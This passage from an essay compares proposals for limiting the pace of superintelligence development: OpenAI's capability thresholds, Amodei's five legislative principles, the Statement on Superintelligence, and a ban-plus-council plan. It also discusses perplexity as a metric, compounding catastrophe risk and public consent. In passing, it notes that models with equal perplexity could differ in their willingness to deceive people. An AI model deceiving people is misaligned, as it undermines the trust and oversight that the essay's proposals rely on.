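In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each threshold.

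They suggest perplexity as a way to measure progress. This is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives each one a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. More generally, for *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*)

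where *n* = *N*. Governments could check such a number much more easily than they could check whether scientists agreed. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts, not how it behaves, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how willing they are to deceive people. It could show when a developer had reached a threshold. It couldn't show that the safeguards were sufficient, and "sufficient" needs the same value judgement as "safely".

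Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Researchers can at least partly test this for the next model. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current text, unless the companies agree on a numerical limit and give an outside body the power to say no.

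Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future. They seem close to the Statement's signatories on this point. The two groups disagree mainly about what companies may do in the meantime.

Amodei's proposal has more detail. He considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great and he believes that people can build AI safely. He wants legislation based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

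1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Governments or licensed testers examine the models, and can block both training and release.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
4. Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds block models whose safety and security have not improved to match.

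The waiting period would end on schedule even if every tester were still worried. Amodei suggests that the law set it at 60 to 90 days. The wait would give people time to find problems, and testers could act on them by blocking the model. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

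In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he doubts that this will be true of superintelligence and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". They disagree about how far experience with present systems can guide people who build much more capable ones, and staged proposals depend heavily on the answer.

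In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He was responding to an essay Amodei published in September, when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. The November proposal partly answers him, since government testers could overrule a company. But until the law changes, Anthropic itself decides whether to stop, which Amodei writes it would do if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

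The four proposals differ in what happens while experts disagree:

| Proposal | What happens by default | What could change that | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody may develop superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody may train more capable general systems | Several conditions, which may include consensus | A council that begins with the United States and China |
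| Altman and Brockman | Companies may develop AI up to the current limit | A developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | Not stated |
| Amodei | Companies may continue at a limited pace | Testers block a model, or its safety falls behind its capability | Governments and licensed testers |

Altman and Brockman's thresholds would work like a series of small bans. If experts couldn't agree that a developer's safeguards were sufficient, the developer would have failed to show that they were and would have to stop at that threshold. So the staged proposals also need a decision rule, and neither includes one for cases where testers disagree. For example, the law would need a rule for whether a company may go ahead if three of five testers approve its model.

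Smaller steps make the experts' task easier, because experts can test the next model but can't yet test superintelligence. Stirling's methods for ignorance also favour reversible steps. But the risks add up. If ten steps each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A government that wanted to keep the total below 1% would have to limit each step to about 0.1%. Governments should therefore set a limit for the whole process, because a series of reasonable decisions could otherwise produce a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start.

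Developers could also train a dangerous system without knowing it. Scher and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once someone has trained such a system, governments have to control its use as well as the training of its successors. A threshold set before training would help only if people could estimate what abilities the training would produce.

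### What public buy-in could settle

Stirling's kind of appraisal seems to fit the Statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in". Scientists have no special authority over how much risk is worth taking, how to share the benefits, or whether people want superintelligence at all. Bengio says the public needs "a much stronger say", and Constantin reports that OpenAI wants society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Neither describes how the public would make such decisions.

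The Statement also doesn't specify which public must agree, or how strongly. In FLI's US poll, most respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe. But scientists can't say whether it is safe until they know how much risk people will accept, so each group would be waiting for the other. Governments could avoid this by first having citizens and their representatives discuss how much risk to take for which benefits. Legislators would then set a limit, experts would estimate the risk, and the government would apply the limit.

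Multicriteria mapping could help the public discussion by showing how often people rank the options differently only because they weight the criteria differently, as the two people in the earlier scoring example did. It would also let people record objections like Moore's. If the only official test were scientific, opponents would have to present moral objections as doubts about safety, much as opponents of Dutch climate policy attacked the science.

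Plural appraisals should inform the scientific condition as well as the public's, because AI experts disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, and people need to know about that disagreement before they can give meaningful consent. If scientists announced that superintelligence was safe without mentioning that 20% of them saw a serious chance of catastrophe, the public might accept a risk it had never heard about. Scientists would appraise what might happen and how likely it is, and the public would appraise which outcomes matter most.

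Companies could try to produce public buy-in, just as they could try to produce scientific agreement. According to thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI". Governments could reduce the effect of a short advertising campaign by measuring opinion several times over a few years and asking about specific risks and benefits instead of whether people like AI.

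To get consent from a map of public opinion, someone would also have to turn it into a yes or a no, perhaps through a referendum or a vote in parliament, and would need a rule for combining countries' answers. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, two governments could at first decide for everyone, although people in every country would share the danger. If every country had to approve lifting the ban, one small country could keep it in place worldwide. If the rule required approval from 60% of the world's population, the largest countries could outvote the rest.
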